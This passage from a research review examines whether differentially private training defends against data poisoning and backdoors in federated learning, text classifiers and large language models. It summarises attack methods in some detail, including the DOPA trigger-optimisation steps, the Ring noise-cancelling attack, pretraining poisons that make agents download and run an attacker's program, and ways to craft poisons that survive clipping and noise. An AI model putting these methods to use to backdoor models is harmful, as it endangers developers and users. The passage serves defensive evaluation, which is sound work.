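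*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compared adding noise at the clients with adding it at the server. In the local version, each client trains with DP-SGD, which protects single records. In the central version, the server clips each client's whole update and adds noise to the average, which protects whole clients. The same ε therefore gives a different guarantee in each version.

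The main EMNIST test had 2,400 clients with 100 images each. The server picked 24 clients per round for 300 rounds, and one of the 24 was malicious. The attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the images "0".

| Defence | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the main task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Norm limit 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Norm limit 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Norm limit 5, slight noise | 16% | about 90% |
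| Client noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Client noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62–69% |
| Server noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Server noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than norm limits. Their EMNIST results support this for a limit of 5 but barely for a limit of 3, which stopped the attack almost as well as server noise at ε = 3 and kept accuracy about 12 percentage points higher. If robustness is the only goal, a well-chosen norm limit was the better defence here. Unlike a norm limit alone, the privacy noise also protects the clients' data.

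Results on the other datasets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker labelled red cars as cats, server noise at ε = 2.8 reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 8%, and accuracy from 84% to 78%. On tweets, which the model classified as positive or negative, server noise at ε = 2.2 reduced the success rate from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from about 80% to 55%, barely better than guessing. On Reddit comments, the attacker taught the model to complete three sentences about London. Even at ε = 1.2, server noise only reduced the success rates from about 80% to between 39% and 50%.

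Every defence worked less well when there were more attackers. In a second EMNIST test, 100 clients took part in every round. With 10 malicious clients, server noise at ε = 3 cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. With 50 malicious clients, a norm limit of 5 cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 47%.

Another weakness of client noise is that the server has to trust each client to add it. When the malicious clients left it out, the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. A likely reason is that clipping and noise weakened only the honest updates, which would otherwise have worked against the backdoor. This problem does not arise when one developer runs DP-SGD on a central dataset, because the developer's own program clips every gradient and adds the noise.

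### Certificates for a number of malicious clients

Client-level privacy can also be used to prove robustness. In *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2022) derive two guarantees that hold when the number of malicious clients is limited, along with versions that limit the number of poisoned examples instead. A certified prediction stays the same whatever the malicious clients do. Certified attack inefficacy limits how much they can gain on average, like the bound by Ma and colleagues for poisoned examples. Because the privacy guarantee covers any change to a client, it also covers updates the attacker writes directly.

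Stronger privacy improved certified attack inefficacy in their experiments, but it did not always improve certified predictions. The limit for votes among DP-SGD models, ln(p₁/p₂)/(2ε), explains the difference if it is applied to clients instead of examples. At ε = 1, if the leading class has probability p₁ = 0.9 and the runner-up has p₂ = 0.05, the limit is 1.4, so the prediction is safe against one malicious client. Halving ε would double the limit if the probabilities stayed the same. But if the extra noise lowers p₁ to 0.6 and raises p₂ to 0.3, the limit falls to 0.7, and the prediction is no longer safe against even one malicious client.

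The guarantees of differential privacy do not explain the protection that Naseri and colleagues measured against many attackers. With 10 malicious clients and ε = 3, group privacy allows the probability of an outcome to grow by a factor of up to e³⁰, a bound too loose to rule out any outcome.

### A single malicious client

In *DOPA*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker far fewer chances to take part in training. One of 100 clients was malicious, and the server picked 10 clients per round. The attack lasted 50 rounds, so the malicious client would take part about five times on average. The attacker did not know which defence the server used.

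DOPA puts most of its effort into the trigger, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 images.

1. Copy the shared model several times (three by default), and train each copy briefly on a different part of the attacker's data with a different learning rate. The copies imitate the different ways in which honest clients might change the model.
2. Calculate how each pixel of the patch should change to make each copy choose the attacker's class.
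3. Combine these changes, and take a larger step when the copies agree.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3, train on images with the finished patch and the attacker's label, and send the update.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 just after the attack ended. Neurotoxin (2022) targets parameters that honest clients rarely change. A3FL (2023) also optimises its trigger.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Norm limit 1.0 | Norm limit 0.1 | Norm limit 1.0 and noise |
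|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 10 | 3.35% | 0.53% | 1.67% |
| A3FL | 1 | 99.24% | 23.69% | 97.46% |
| A3FL | 5 | 100% | 79.36% | 100% |
| DOPA | 1 | 100% | 90.64% | 100% |

The tighter limit worked well against A3FL with one client but not against DOPA. The DOPA result is surprising because a limit of 0.1 leaves the attacker almost no influence. If clients have equal weight, five updates of length 0.1, each averaged with nine others, can directly move the model by at most 0.05.

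The trigger explains part of the result. When Qin and colleagues applied a finished DOPA trigger to a model that had never received a malicious update, the model still predicted the attacker's class 50.38% of the time. Limiting updates cannot prevent errors that a clean model already makes. On CIFAR-10, poisoning may therefore account for only about half of the success rate.

Poisoning seems to matter more on Tiny ImageNet. There, DOPA succeeded 90.45% of the time against norm clipping but only 0.88% against Krum, a defence that keeps the update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. Krum probably excluded the malicious client, which suggests that the trigger rarely worked without poisoned updates. All these experiments used a single random seed, so small differences between the figures mean little.

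An attacker who only supplies data could optimise a trigger in the same way if they had a similar model to practise on. Most tests of DP-SGD against backdoors have used fixed patches, so they may underestimate this kind of attacker.

### Privacy noise as camouflage

Many servers also filter out updates that look unusual. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, show that noise added by clients can defeat such filters. Their attack, Ring, needs at least two malicious clients in the same round. Each malicious client draws random noise, as an honest client would, then subtracts the average of the group's noise. Suppose three malicious clients draw 2, −1 and 5 for one parameter. The average is 2, so they add 0, −3 and 3, which sum to zero. Each update looks noisy, but the noise cancels when the server adds the updates, leaving the backdoor in place.

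The experiments used 120 clients with 30 in each round, six of them malicious. Half the data on each malicious client carried the backdoor. Honest clients trained with DP-SGD. The table gives attack success rates on MNIST at ε = 5 and C = 10, for malicious clients that follow the privacy rules, skip them or use Ring.

| Server's filter | Follow the rules | Skip the rules | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
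| None | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSight | 96% | 11% | 100% |
| Flame | 69% | 11% | 100% |
| FreqFed | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Krum | 77% | 100% | 100% |

Ring succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across four datasets and six filters, compared with 57.5% for attackers who followed the rules and 51.9% for those who did not.

Ring depends on noise strong enough to hide its malicious updates. When the noise was weakened by raising ε to 10 or lowering C to 1, Ring's success rate on MNIST dropped below 20% against Krum, Flame and FreqFed. With only two malicious clients, the noise in one update is the exact opposite of the noise in the other. A filter called MESAS used this to hold Ring's success rate to 4%.

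Extra noise from the server does not cancel out, but on MNIST it cut Ring's success rate only to 42%, while accuracy fell to 11%, about the level of random guessing among ten digits. If the server adds all the noise, Ring has no client noise to imitate, so it poses no threat to a developer who runs DP-SGD centrally.

The malicious clients that followed the rules are more relevant to DP-SGD, because clipping and noise applied to them as they would to a data poisoner. About 10% of the training data carried the backdoor. With no filter and ε = 1, the attack succeeded 77% of the time and accuracy was 79%. At ε = 5, lowering C from 20 to 1 reduced the success rate from 98% to 72%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. With two malicious clients instead of six, and C back at 10, the success rate was 41%. Per-example clipping and noise gave some protection against small poison budgets here, but tighter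 clipping reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack's success rate.

### Why a fixed norm limit does not settle the matter

A norm limit M has to be large enough for honest updates, or the model learns slowly, so the attacker can send updates just as large. The limit also applies to each round separately, so an attacker with a steady share s of the clients can move the model by up to s·M·T over T rounds. Whether these changes accumulate depends mainly on how strongly honest clients' updates counteract them, and the attacker can influence that by choosing rare inputs or a trigger that is easy to learn.

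A limit that stops one attack may not stop another. On EMNIST, a limit of 3 stopped an attacker who targeted ordinary digits, but a limit of 2 failed against one who used old church records. Letting the limit vary is also unreliable. Qin and colleagues' defence limits how far each update may lie from the median of all the updates. The DOPA attack's success rate against it was 51% on Tiny ImageNet and 100% on CIFAR-10.

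## Evidence from language models

Most experiments so far have used small image classifiers. On text, DP-SGD has stopped backdoors that relied on few poisoned examples, even in a model with three billion parameters, but it failed against attacks that used more. Nobody appears to have tested it against poisons in the web text used to pretrain large language models.

### Text classifiers

In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied gradient shaping to three datasets. IMDb has 25,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, DBPedia has 560,000 encyclopedia entries on 14 topics, and TREC has 5,452 short questions of six types. The models were a simple bag-of-words classifier, a convolutional network and BERT, a pre-trained language model with 109 million parameters.

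In the main attack, the attacker put the phrase "differential privacy" in front of some examples from one class and relabelled them as another. The poison budget was 100 reviews, 500 entries or 25 questions, always less than 0.5% of the data. The table shows some of the results for clipping without noise. Xu and colleagues subtracted the errors each model made without the trigger from its attack success rate, so the rates can fall slightly below zero.

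| Dataset | Model | C | Attack success rate, without → with clipping | Accuracy, without → with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Convolutional | 10⁻⁶ | 88.3% → 2.7% | 88.0% → 83.9% |
| IMDb | BERT | 10⁻⁵ | 90.7% → −0.9% | 88.2% → 84.8% |
| DBPedia | Convolutional | 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% → 0.2% | 98.3% → 98.5% |
| DBPedia | BERT | 10⁻⁵ | 75.0% → −0.2% | 95.6% → 99.2% |
| TREC | Convolutional | 10⁻⁶ | 98.7% → 80.2% | 91.0% → 78.2% |
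| TREC | BERT | 10⁻⁶ | 100% → 95.0% | 95.8% → 92.8% |

These clipping norms are so small that almost every gradient is probably longer than C, so clipping gives nearly all examples gradients of the same length, and a surprising example counts for no more than an ordinary one. Clipping this tightly worked well on the two datasets with longer texts but failed on TREC, where the average question has 11 words and a two-word trigger is a large part of the input.

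A defender would have trouble finding the right clipping norm, C, because accuracy can be nearly the same whether or not clipping stops the attack. For the convolutional network on DBPedia, lowering C from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ reduced the attack's success rate from 98.8% to 0.2%, while accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 98.5%. According to the paper's text, C = 10⁻⁴ stopped this attack, but the paper's full results contradict this.

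Models trained with clipping also needed more epochs, an average of 28.7 compared with 8.9 for ordinary training. The longer training may explain why BERT was more accurate on DBPedia with clipping, since the undefended model stopped after two epochs.

For BERT, Xu and colleagues also compared clipping alone, noise alone, and both together. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the accuracy.

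| Dataset and settings | Clipping only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, C = 10⁻⁴, σ = 0.005 | 50.1% / 87.4% | 90.8% / 87.5% | 33.9% / 86.8% |
| DBPedia, C = 10⁻³, σ = 0.005 | 99.4% / 99.1% | 99.2% / 99.1% | 44.5% / 99.2% |
| TREC, C = 10⁻⁶, σ = 0.1 | 95.1% / 92.8% | 80.2% / 87.2% | 30.8% / 87.4% |

Combining clipping and noise always worked better than using either alone at the same settings. On IMDb and DBPedia, however, tighter clipping alone worked even better. TREC was the only dataset where the combination achieved a result that neither method could match alone at a similar accuracy.

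A noise multiplier of 0.005 is far too small for a useful privacy guarantee, and the paper reports no ε. But the noise still has a larger norm than the summed gradients. With 109 million parameters, the noise norm is about 52C, where C is the clipping threshold, while the clipped gradients of a batch of 32 can add up to at most 32C.

A second attack used an ordinary trained model to find the three-word trigger, such as "unfunny" repeated three times, that would most disrupt its predictions for a class. These triggers were sometimes harder to stop than a fixed phrase. On DBPedia, a clipping norm of 10⁻⁵ stopped the fixed phrase on the convolutional network, but the optimised trigger still succeeded 98.6% of the time. Stopping it took a norm of 10⁻⁷, which reduced accuracy to 96.8%. Even this attack was not adaptive, because the attacker chose the words without taking clipping or noise into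 account.

### Fine-tuning a model with three billion parameters

The tests by Waheed and colleagues come closer to current practice. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open language model, on 67,349 examples to tell positive from negative film reviews. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The attacker inserted the meaningless word "cf" at a random place in some reviews and gave those reviews the target label. The clean, undefended model was 95.8% accurate. The table gives averages over five runs.

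| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate, no defence | Attack success rate, ε = 8 | Attack success rate, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 / ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% / 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% / 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% / 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% / 88.1% |

At ε = 8 and 67 poisons, DP-SGD removed almost all of the attack's effect, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. This is one of the best results for the defence on any kind of data. The same settings gave almost no protection against 3,367 poisons, so testing with a single poison budget can be very misleading.

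Waheed and colleagues link the pattern to Ma and colleagues' theorem, in which protection weakens as the number of poisons grows. The theorem matches the trend but cannot explain the size of the effect. Even at ε = 1, group privacy allows 67 poisons to multiply the probability of any outcome by e⁶⁷, so the bound is too loose to rule anything out. Moving from ε = 8 to ε = 1 tightened the guarantee enormously but hardly changed the attack success rate. Clipping and light noise may therefore provide most of the protection, in which case the stricter setting mainly reduces accuracy.

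The experiment also included ONION, a filter that deletes words that a language model finds out of place. ONION held the attack success rate between 6.8% and 8.3% at every poison budget and lowered accuracy by about two points. This made it more dependable than DP-SGD against a rare word in a short review. ONION did much worse on question answering in *GradSentry*, where a similar rare-word attack still had a success rate above 90% on three of four datasets. It also did little there against a trigger based on a biblical writing style.

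The attack on Llama was not adaptive, and the model only had to choose between two labels. An assistant that writes whole answers gives an attacker more possible targets. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker tries to make a language model memorise a secret in someone else's training data. The poisons raise the loss on texts that resemble the secret, so that ordinary training on the secret leaves a sharp minimum there, which the attacker can find later. An attacker who controls only data can craft such poisons by gradient matching. The paper reports that differential privacy as currently deployed does not stop the attack. Because the attack aims to extract data, the result is little evidence of how well backdoors survive, but it is a reason not to assume that a model described as differentially private is protected from poisoning in general.

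### Attacks with a near-constant number of documents

Developers of large language models worry most about poisoning during pretraining, because anyone can publish web pages that may end up in the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would be a huge amount of text for a large model.

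The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document started with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a short trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. With three random seeds per configuration, the study covered 72 models.

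Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger was enough to mean noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, although those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

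The paper doesn't state whether the main training runs clipped gradients. Other runs resumed training Pythia, a family of public models, with its original settings. Language model training usually clips the gradient of the whole batch. Even if all these runs did so, it would not have limited any single document's influence, because whole-batch clipping scales down poisoned and clean gradients by the same factor.

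In the Pythia runs, poisons packed densely into a few batches worked less well than the same number spread over more batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. Per-example clipping limits the size of each step but not how many steps contain a poison, so an attacker might still benefit from scattering poisoned documents through the data.

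With 1,000 training examples, cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisons needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, an increase of only 4.5 times. Clipping differs from a lower learning rate because it shortens long gradients more than short ones, but this result suggests that even strong clipping might only multiply the attacker's work by a modest factor, as it did on Purchase-100.

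The gibberish attack may also be unusually easy to counter with clipping. Random tokens are unpredictable, so the loss on these documents stays high and their gradients probably stay large. Other poisons can be ordinary prose. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that state as fact that a certain trigger calls for a certain command. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run the attacker's program.

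The attack worked on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.1% in the 600-million-parameter model when poisons made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". An attack counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, with a success rate of 10.5% in the larger model.

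Small amounts of poison worked much less well here than in the gibberish attack. With 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts in a single run. The 250 gibberish documents contained a similar amount of text (about 420,000 tokens). The figure of 250 therefore applies only to a simple behaviour measured before any further training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, later training on clean examples of the correct behaviour largely removed the language-switching backdoor. The backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues, however, survived when the model was trained on clean data to act as an agent.

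### Pretraining with DP-SGD

Google has shown that a developer can pretrain a language model entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained on the 13-trillion-token dataset from Google's earlier Gemma 2. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a document, a website or an author.

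Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The batches have to be this large to outweigh the noise. Over a billion parameters, the noise has a total length of about 19,400C, while the clipped gradients can add up to 518,000C. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens. Training computation grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so this one-billion-parameter model took about 16 times as much computation as one of the 13-billion-parameter models in the poisoning study.

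The table compares the benchmark scores, in per cent, of VaultGemma, Gemma 3 (a newer model of the same size trained without differential privacy) and GPT-2 (which OpenAI released in 2019).

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
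| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text the models generated. On AI topics, the average score was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, almost the same as GPT-2.

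The guarantee against poisoning weakens quickly as the number of poisoned sequences grows. Suppose a model trained on clean data would show the attacker's behaviour in one run out of a thousand. At ε = 2, group privacy allows three poisoned sequences to raise that chance to 40%. With four, the bound is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. With 250, the bound multiplies the original probability by e⁵⁰⁰.

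The guarantee is weaker when counted in documents instead of sequences. The gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If VaultGemma's training program had cut them into blocks of 1,024, each document would have spanned 2.6 sequences on average, so two documents could exhaust the guarantee. The program could also sample the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee.

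The signal-to-noise ratio γm√T/σ gives a less pessimistic estimate. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so the probability γ that a given sequence enters a given batch is about 0.00004. The ratio is then 0.02 for one poisoned sequence, 0.4 for 20 and 5.2 for 250. If noise alone would push the model past the attacker's threshold in 1% of runs, 20 poisoned sequences would raise that to about 3%, and with 250 the attack would almost certainly succeed.

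Like the earlier calculations, the ratio assumes ideal poisons, which favours the attacker. Variation among the half a million clean sequences in each batch would also help to mask the effect of real poisons. VaultGemma might therefore resist 250 poisoned documents in practice, but neither the guarantee nor this estimate is a reason to rely on that.

The benchmark scores offer indirect evidence of some resistance. VaultGemma's score fell most on TriviaQA, which tests facts that may appear only a few times in the training data. Sinha and colleagues also prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Private training seems to suppress rare patterns in text, as it suppressed the rare digit in MNIST, and a backdoor is also a rare pattern. However, a model can learn a trigger that appears in 250 documents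 more easily than a passage that appears once.

### Filtering by the spectrum of gradients

GradSentry removes suspicious examples before fine-tuning starts. It uses the internal structure of a gradient, whereas clipping uses only the gradient's length. GradSentry uses the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns internal features into a score for every possible token. This gradient is a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions.

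1. Compute the gradient of the last layer for one example, and keep an eighth of its rows and an eighth of its columns to save time.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values, and divide each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆.
3. Calculate the spectral entropy, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p₁₆ ln p₁₆) / ln 16.
4. Repeat for all examples, and look for two peaks in the distribution of H. Set the threshold at the lowest point between them, or at a default of 0.7 if there is no clear gap.
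5. Remove every example above the threshold.

The entropy H is 0 if one direction holds the whole gradient, 0.25 if two directions share it equally, and 1 if all 16 share it equally. Scaling the gradient doesn't change H, so the filter can catch poisons whose gradients are too small for clipping to affect. According to *GradSentry*, poisons have high entropy because they have to preserve normal answers while teaching the model a new link between trigger and output.

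The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets under four attacks, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The backdoor added an invitation to click on a malicious link. Without a defence, attack success rates ranged from 50% to 99.5%. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and reduced the attack success rate to zero in each.

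When the data contained no poisoned examples, GradSentry discarded 10.6% of WebQA but less than 1% of each of the other three datasets. Under the rare-word attack, the published scores imply that it removed about 270 clean examples from WebQA along with the 340 poisoned ones.

The filter may be partly detecting long answers, which would be a simpler explanation for these results than the double task. Each token that contributes to the loss adds one direction to the gradient of the last layer. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer cannot have an entropy above 0.25. Many answers in question-answering datasets are short, and the malicious invitation adds at least half a dozen words. If the filter is detecting length, it would miss a backdoor that only changes "positive" to "negative", and it might struggle to separate poisons from clean data when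 all the answers are long.

The developers also tested an attacker who knows how the filter works. This attacker expands the question with sentences that ask for a careful answer, and keeps 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the malicious link. GradSentry still caught every poison on all four datasets, but neither change shortens the malicious text or directly reduces the entropy. The developers acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search for low-entropy poisons that still plant the backdoor, and they claim robustness only to the attacks they tested.

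The tests also covered only poison rates from 1% to 90%, whereas the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed less than 0.1% of the largest dataset. With so few poisons, the distribution might have no second peak, in which case the filter would use its default threshold of 0.7. For some models the best threshold was around 0.8, so the default could remove many more clean examples.

Scoring examples one at a time also misses interactions between them. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that small sets of poisons that failed to plant a backdoor when models were fine-tuned on them alone did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The model could learn from the clean examples that the trigger distinguished the poisoned ones. A filter that scores each example separately has no basis for removing these clean examples. Per-example clipping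 has a similar limitation, since it bounds each poison's own contribution but not how much clean data strengthens the poison's effect.

### Untested combinations

No one appears to have pretrained a language model on poisoned text with DP-SGD, or with per-example clipping alone, and then tested whether the trigger worked. These experiments would matter most to a developer of large language models. Souly and colleagues trained without per-example clipping, and Sinha and colleagues did not report any poisoning tests on VaultGemma.

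The evidence on fine-tuning comes from classifiers. It does not cover whether private fine-tuning would protect an assistant from a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues planted such a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but without a defence. The test on the three-billion-parameter model did not include a run with clipping but without noise, so it does not show whether clipping alone would give the same protection without the loss of accuracy that noise causes. None of the backdoor attacks on DP-SGD in these text experiments was adapted to the defence.

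## How to test a claim of robustness against an adaptive poisoner

Goldblum and colleagues called DP-SGD successful in defending against poisoning, citing experiments by Hong and colleagues. Razmi and colleagues found the same results unpromising for backdoors. The experiments could not settle the disagreement because the attacker did not design the poisons to get past clipping or noise. A claim of robustness needs to be tested with poisons designed for that purpose.

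### How fixed attacks mislead

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters that remove unusual examples before training. One measured how far an example lies from the centre of its class, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two classes. The other three flagged examples with a high training loss, a poor fit to the main directions of the data, or a large distance to their nearest neighbours. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and the defender trained a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean data.

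Older attacks failed against these filters, so Koh and colleagues designed new ones. They placed the poisons close together, so that each had near neighbours and the model was more likely to fit the whole group. They proved that, for this kind of classifier and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker needs only two distinct poisons, one per class, repeated as often as the budget allows. They also treated the filters as constraints and searched for the most damaging poisons that would pass them.

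The new attacks raised the test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of emails for training spam detectors, and from 12% to 29% on IMDb film reviews. An older gradient-based attack, even when adjusted to respect the filters' limits, could not raise the Enron error above 10%. A defender who tested only that attack on Enron would have seen at most a third of the increase in error that the new attacks caused.

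An adaptive attack can still be a poor test of a defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. Almost all the papers proposing these defences had included an adaptive attack, yet Tramèr and colleagues got past every defence. One common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defence needs its own attack.

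*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, with knowledge of the defence and limited only by the agreed threat model. If a developer changes the clipping norm C or the noise multiplier σ after the test, the attacker has to be allowed to start again.

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found gaps in their evaluations. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and fewer than half reported accuracy on clean data. The review recommends testing against an adaptive attacker, repeating runs, putting equal effort into tuning every defence, and reporting results without any attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes a similar criticism of work on prompt injection, where attackers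 hide instructions in text that a model reads. The procedure below applies these principles to clipping and noise.

### Setting the rules

The tester first writes down the attacker's goal, how many examples the attacker can add or replace, whether the attacker controls their labels, and when during training the examples arrive. The attacker should know C, σ, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the network, as well as the initial weights if the developer starts from a public model. Only the random draws of noise and batches stay secret. Keeping C or σ secret would give little protection, because developers choose from a fairly small range of values and an attacker can craft poisons that work across it.

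A test against a less informed attacker is a useful addition, but it can make a defence look better than it is. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-ran several attacks under varying conditions. Three succeeded 69–92% of the time in roughly their original set-ups, but less than 20% of the time when the victim used a network the attacker had not seen.

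Other details of the set-up mattered just as much. Feature Collision, the clean-label attack that Hong and colleagues used against DP-SGD, had a success rate of 92% in its original setting. The rate fell to 51% with plain SGD and random flips and crops, and to 1.33% when the victim trained from scratch under the benchmark's standard conditions, although none of these victims had a defence against poisoning. Every defended run therefore needs an undefended control with the same data, network and training settings. If the attack rarely works in the control, the test provides almost no evidence about the defence.

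Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that an attack's success depended heavily on the two classes involved, and some of the original papers had tested only one pair, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Their benchmark draws targets and classes at random. Results also changed with dataset size even when poisons stayed at 1% of the data, so a tester should report the number of poisons as well as their share.

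### Crafting poisons against the defended training run

The program that crafts the poisons has to include the defence. For DP-SGD, it must compute each poison's gradient, clip it to length C and only then add the gradients up. Suppose the attacker wants to push the model in the direction (1, 0) and has ten poisons, one with gradient (10, 0) and nine with gradient (0, 1). The gradients sum to (10, 9), whose cosine similarity with the desired direction is 0.74. After clipping to C = 1, the sum is (1, 9) and the similarity is only 0.11. An attacker who measured alignment before clipping would think these were good poisons. Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of fault in many tests, where even a perfect solution to the attacker's optimisation problem did not guarantee a successful attack.

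To handle the noise, the attacker can average over simulated draws. If L(x, r) is the attacker's loss for the poisons x when training draws the noise r, the slope to follow over n draws is

(1/n) · (∇L(x, r₁) + ∇L(x, r₂) + … + ∇L(x, rₙ))

Simple models allow a faster attack. In one of their attacks, Koh and colleagues first choose bad parameters, θ*, for the defender's training to reach. They then look for poisons that make the total gradient zero at θ*, so that training settles there. On the Enron data this attack reached a test error of 17% in 27 seconds, while an attack that followed the gradient of the test loss took 286 minutes.

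Koh and colleagues did not study clipping, but the idea carries over to clipped training without noise. Training can settle at θ* only if the clipped gradients of all the examples cancel out there. Each poison contributes a length of at most C, so the number of poisons m must satisfy

m ≥ ‖sum of the clipped clean gradients at θ*‖ / C

If 10,000 clean examples have an average clipped gradient of length 0.01C at θ*, the attacker needs at least 100 poisons. A tester can calculate this minimum for many choices of θ* before crafting any poisons. But 100 poisons may not be enough, because real examples may be unable to produce the gradients the attacker needs.

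For large models, which examples an attacker poisons can matter more than how the attacker alters them. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in three backdoor settings, keeping the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisons fixed in each. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples carried the backdoor. Most tests pick these examples at random, but a tester who does so would need about 300 poison sets to have a 95% chance of including one of the strongest 1%.

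Their search method, SAILS, finds strong sets with fewer training runs.

1. Choose some poison sets at random, fine-tune a model on each and record the attack success rate.
2. Train a small language model to predict the success rate from the text of the poisons.
3. Use it to score a very large number of new sets, then fine-tune models on the most promising few and some random ones.
4. Add the new results to the predictor's training data and repeat from step 2.

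SAILS scores whole sets of poisons, and it raised attack success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that estimate each example's effect separately. Scoring sets helps because strong poisons may duplicate each other's effect and weak ones may reinforce each other. SAILS needs only the measured success rate, not gradients, so a tester could run it against a model trained with clipping and noise. A predictor trained on small fine-tuning runs also worked for full-scale ones, which would save a lot of computation with a training method as slow as DP-SGD. But noise would make each measurement less reliable, so the search would probably need several runs per set.

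### Raising the poison budget until the attack works

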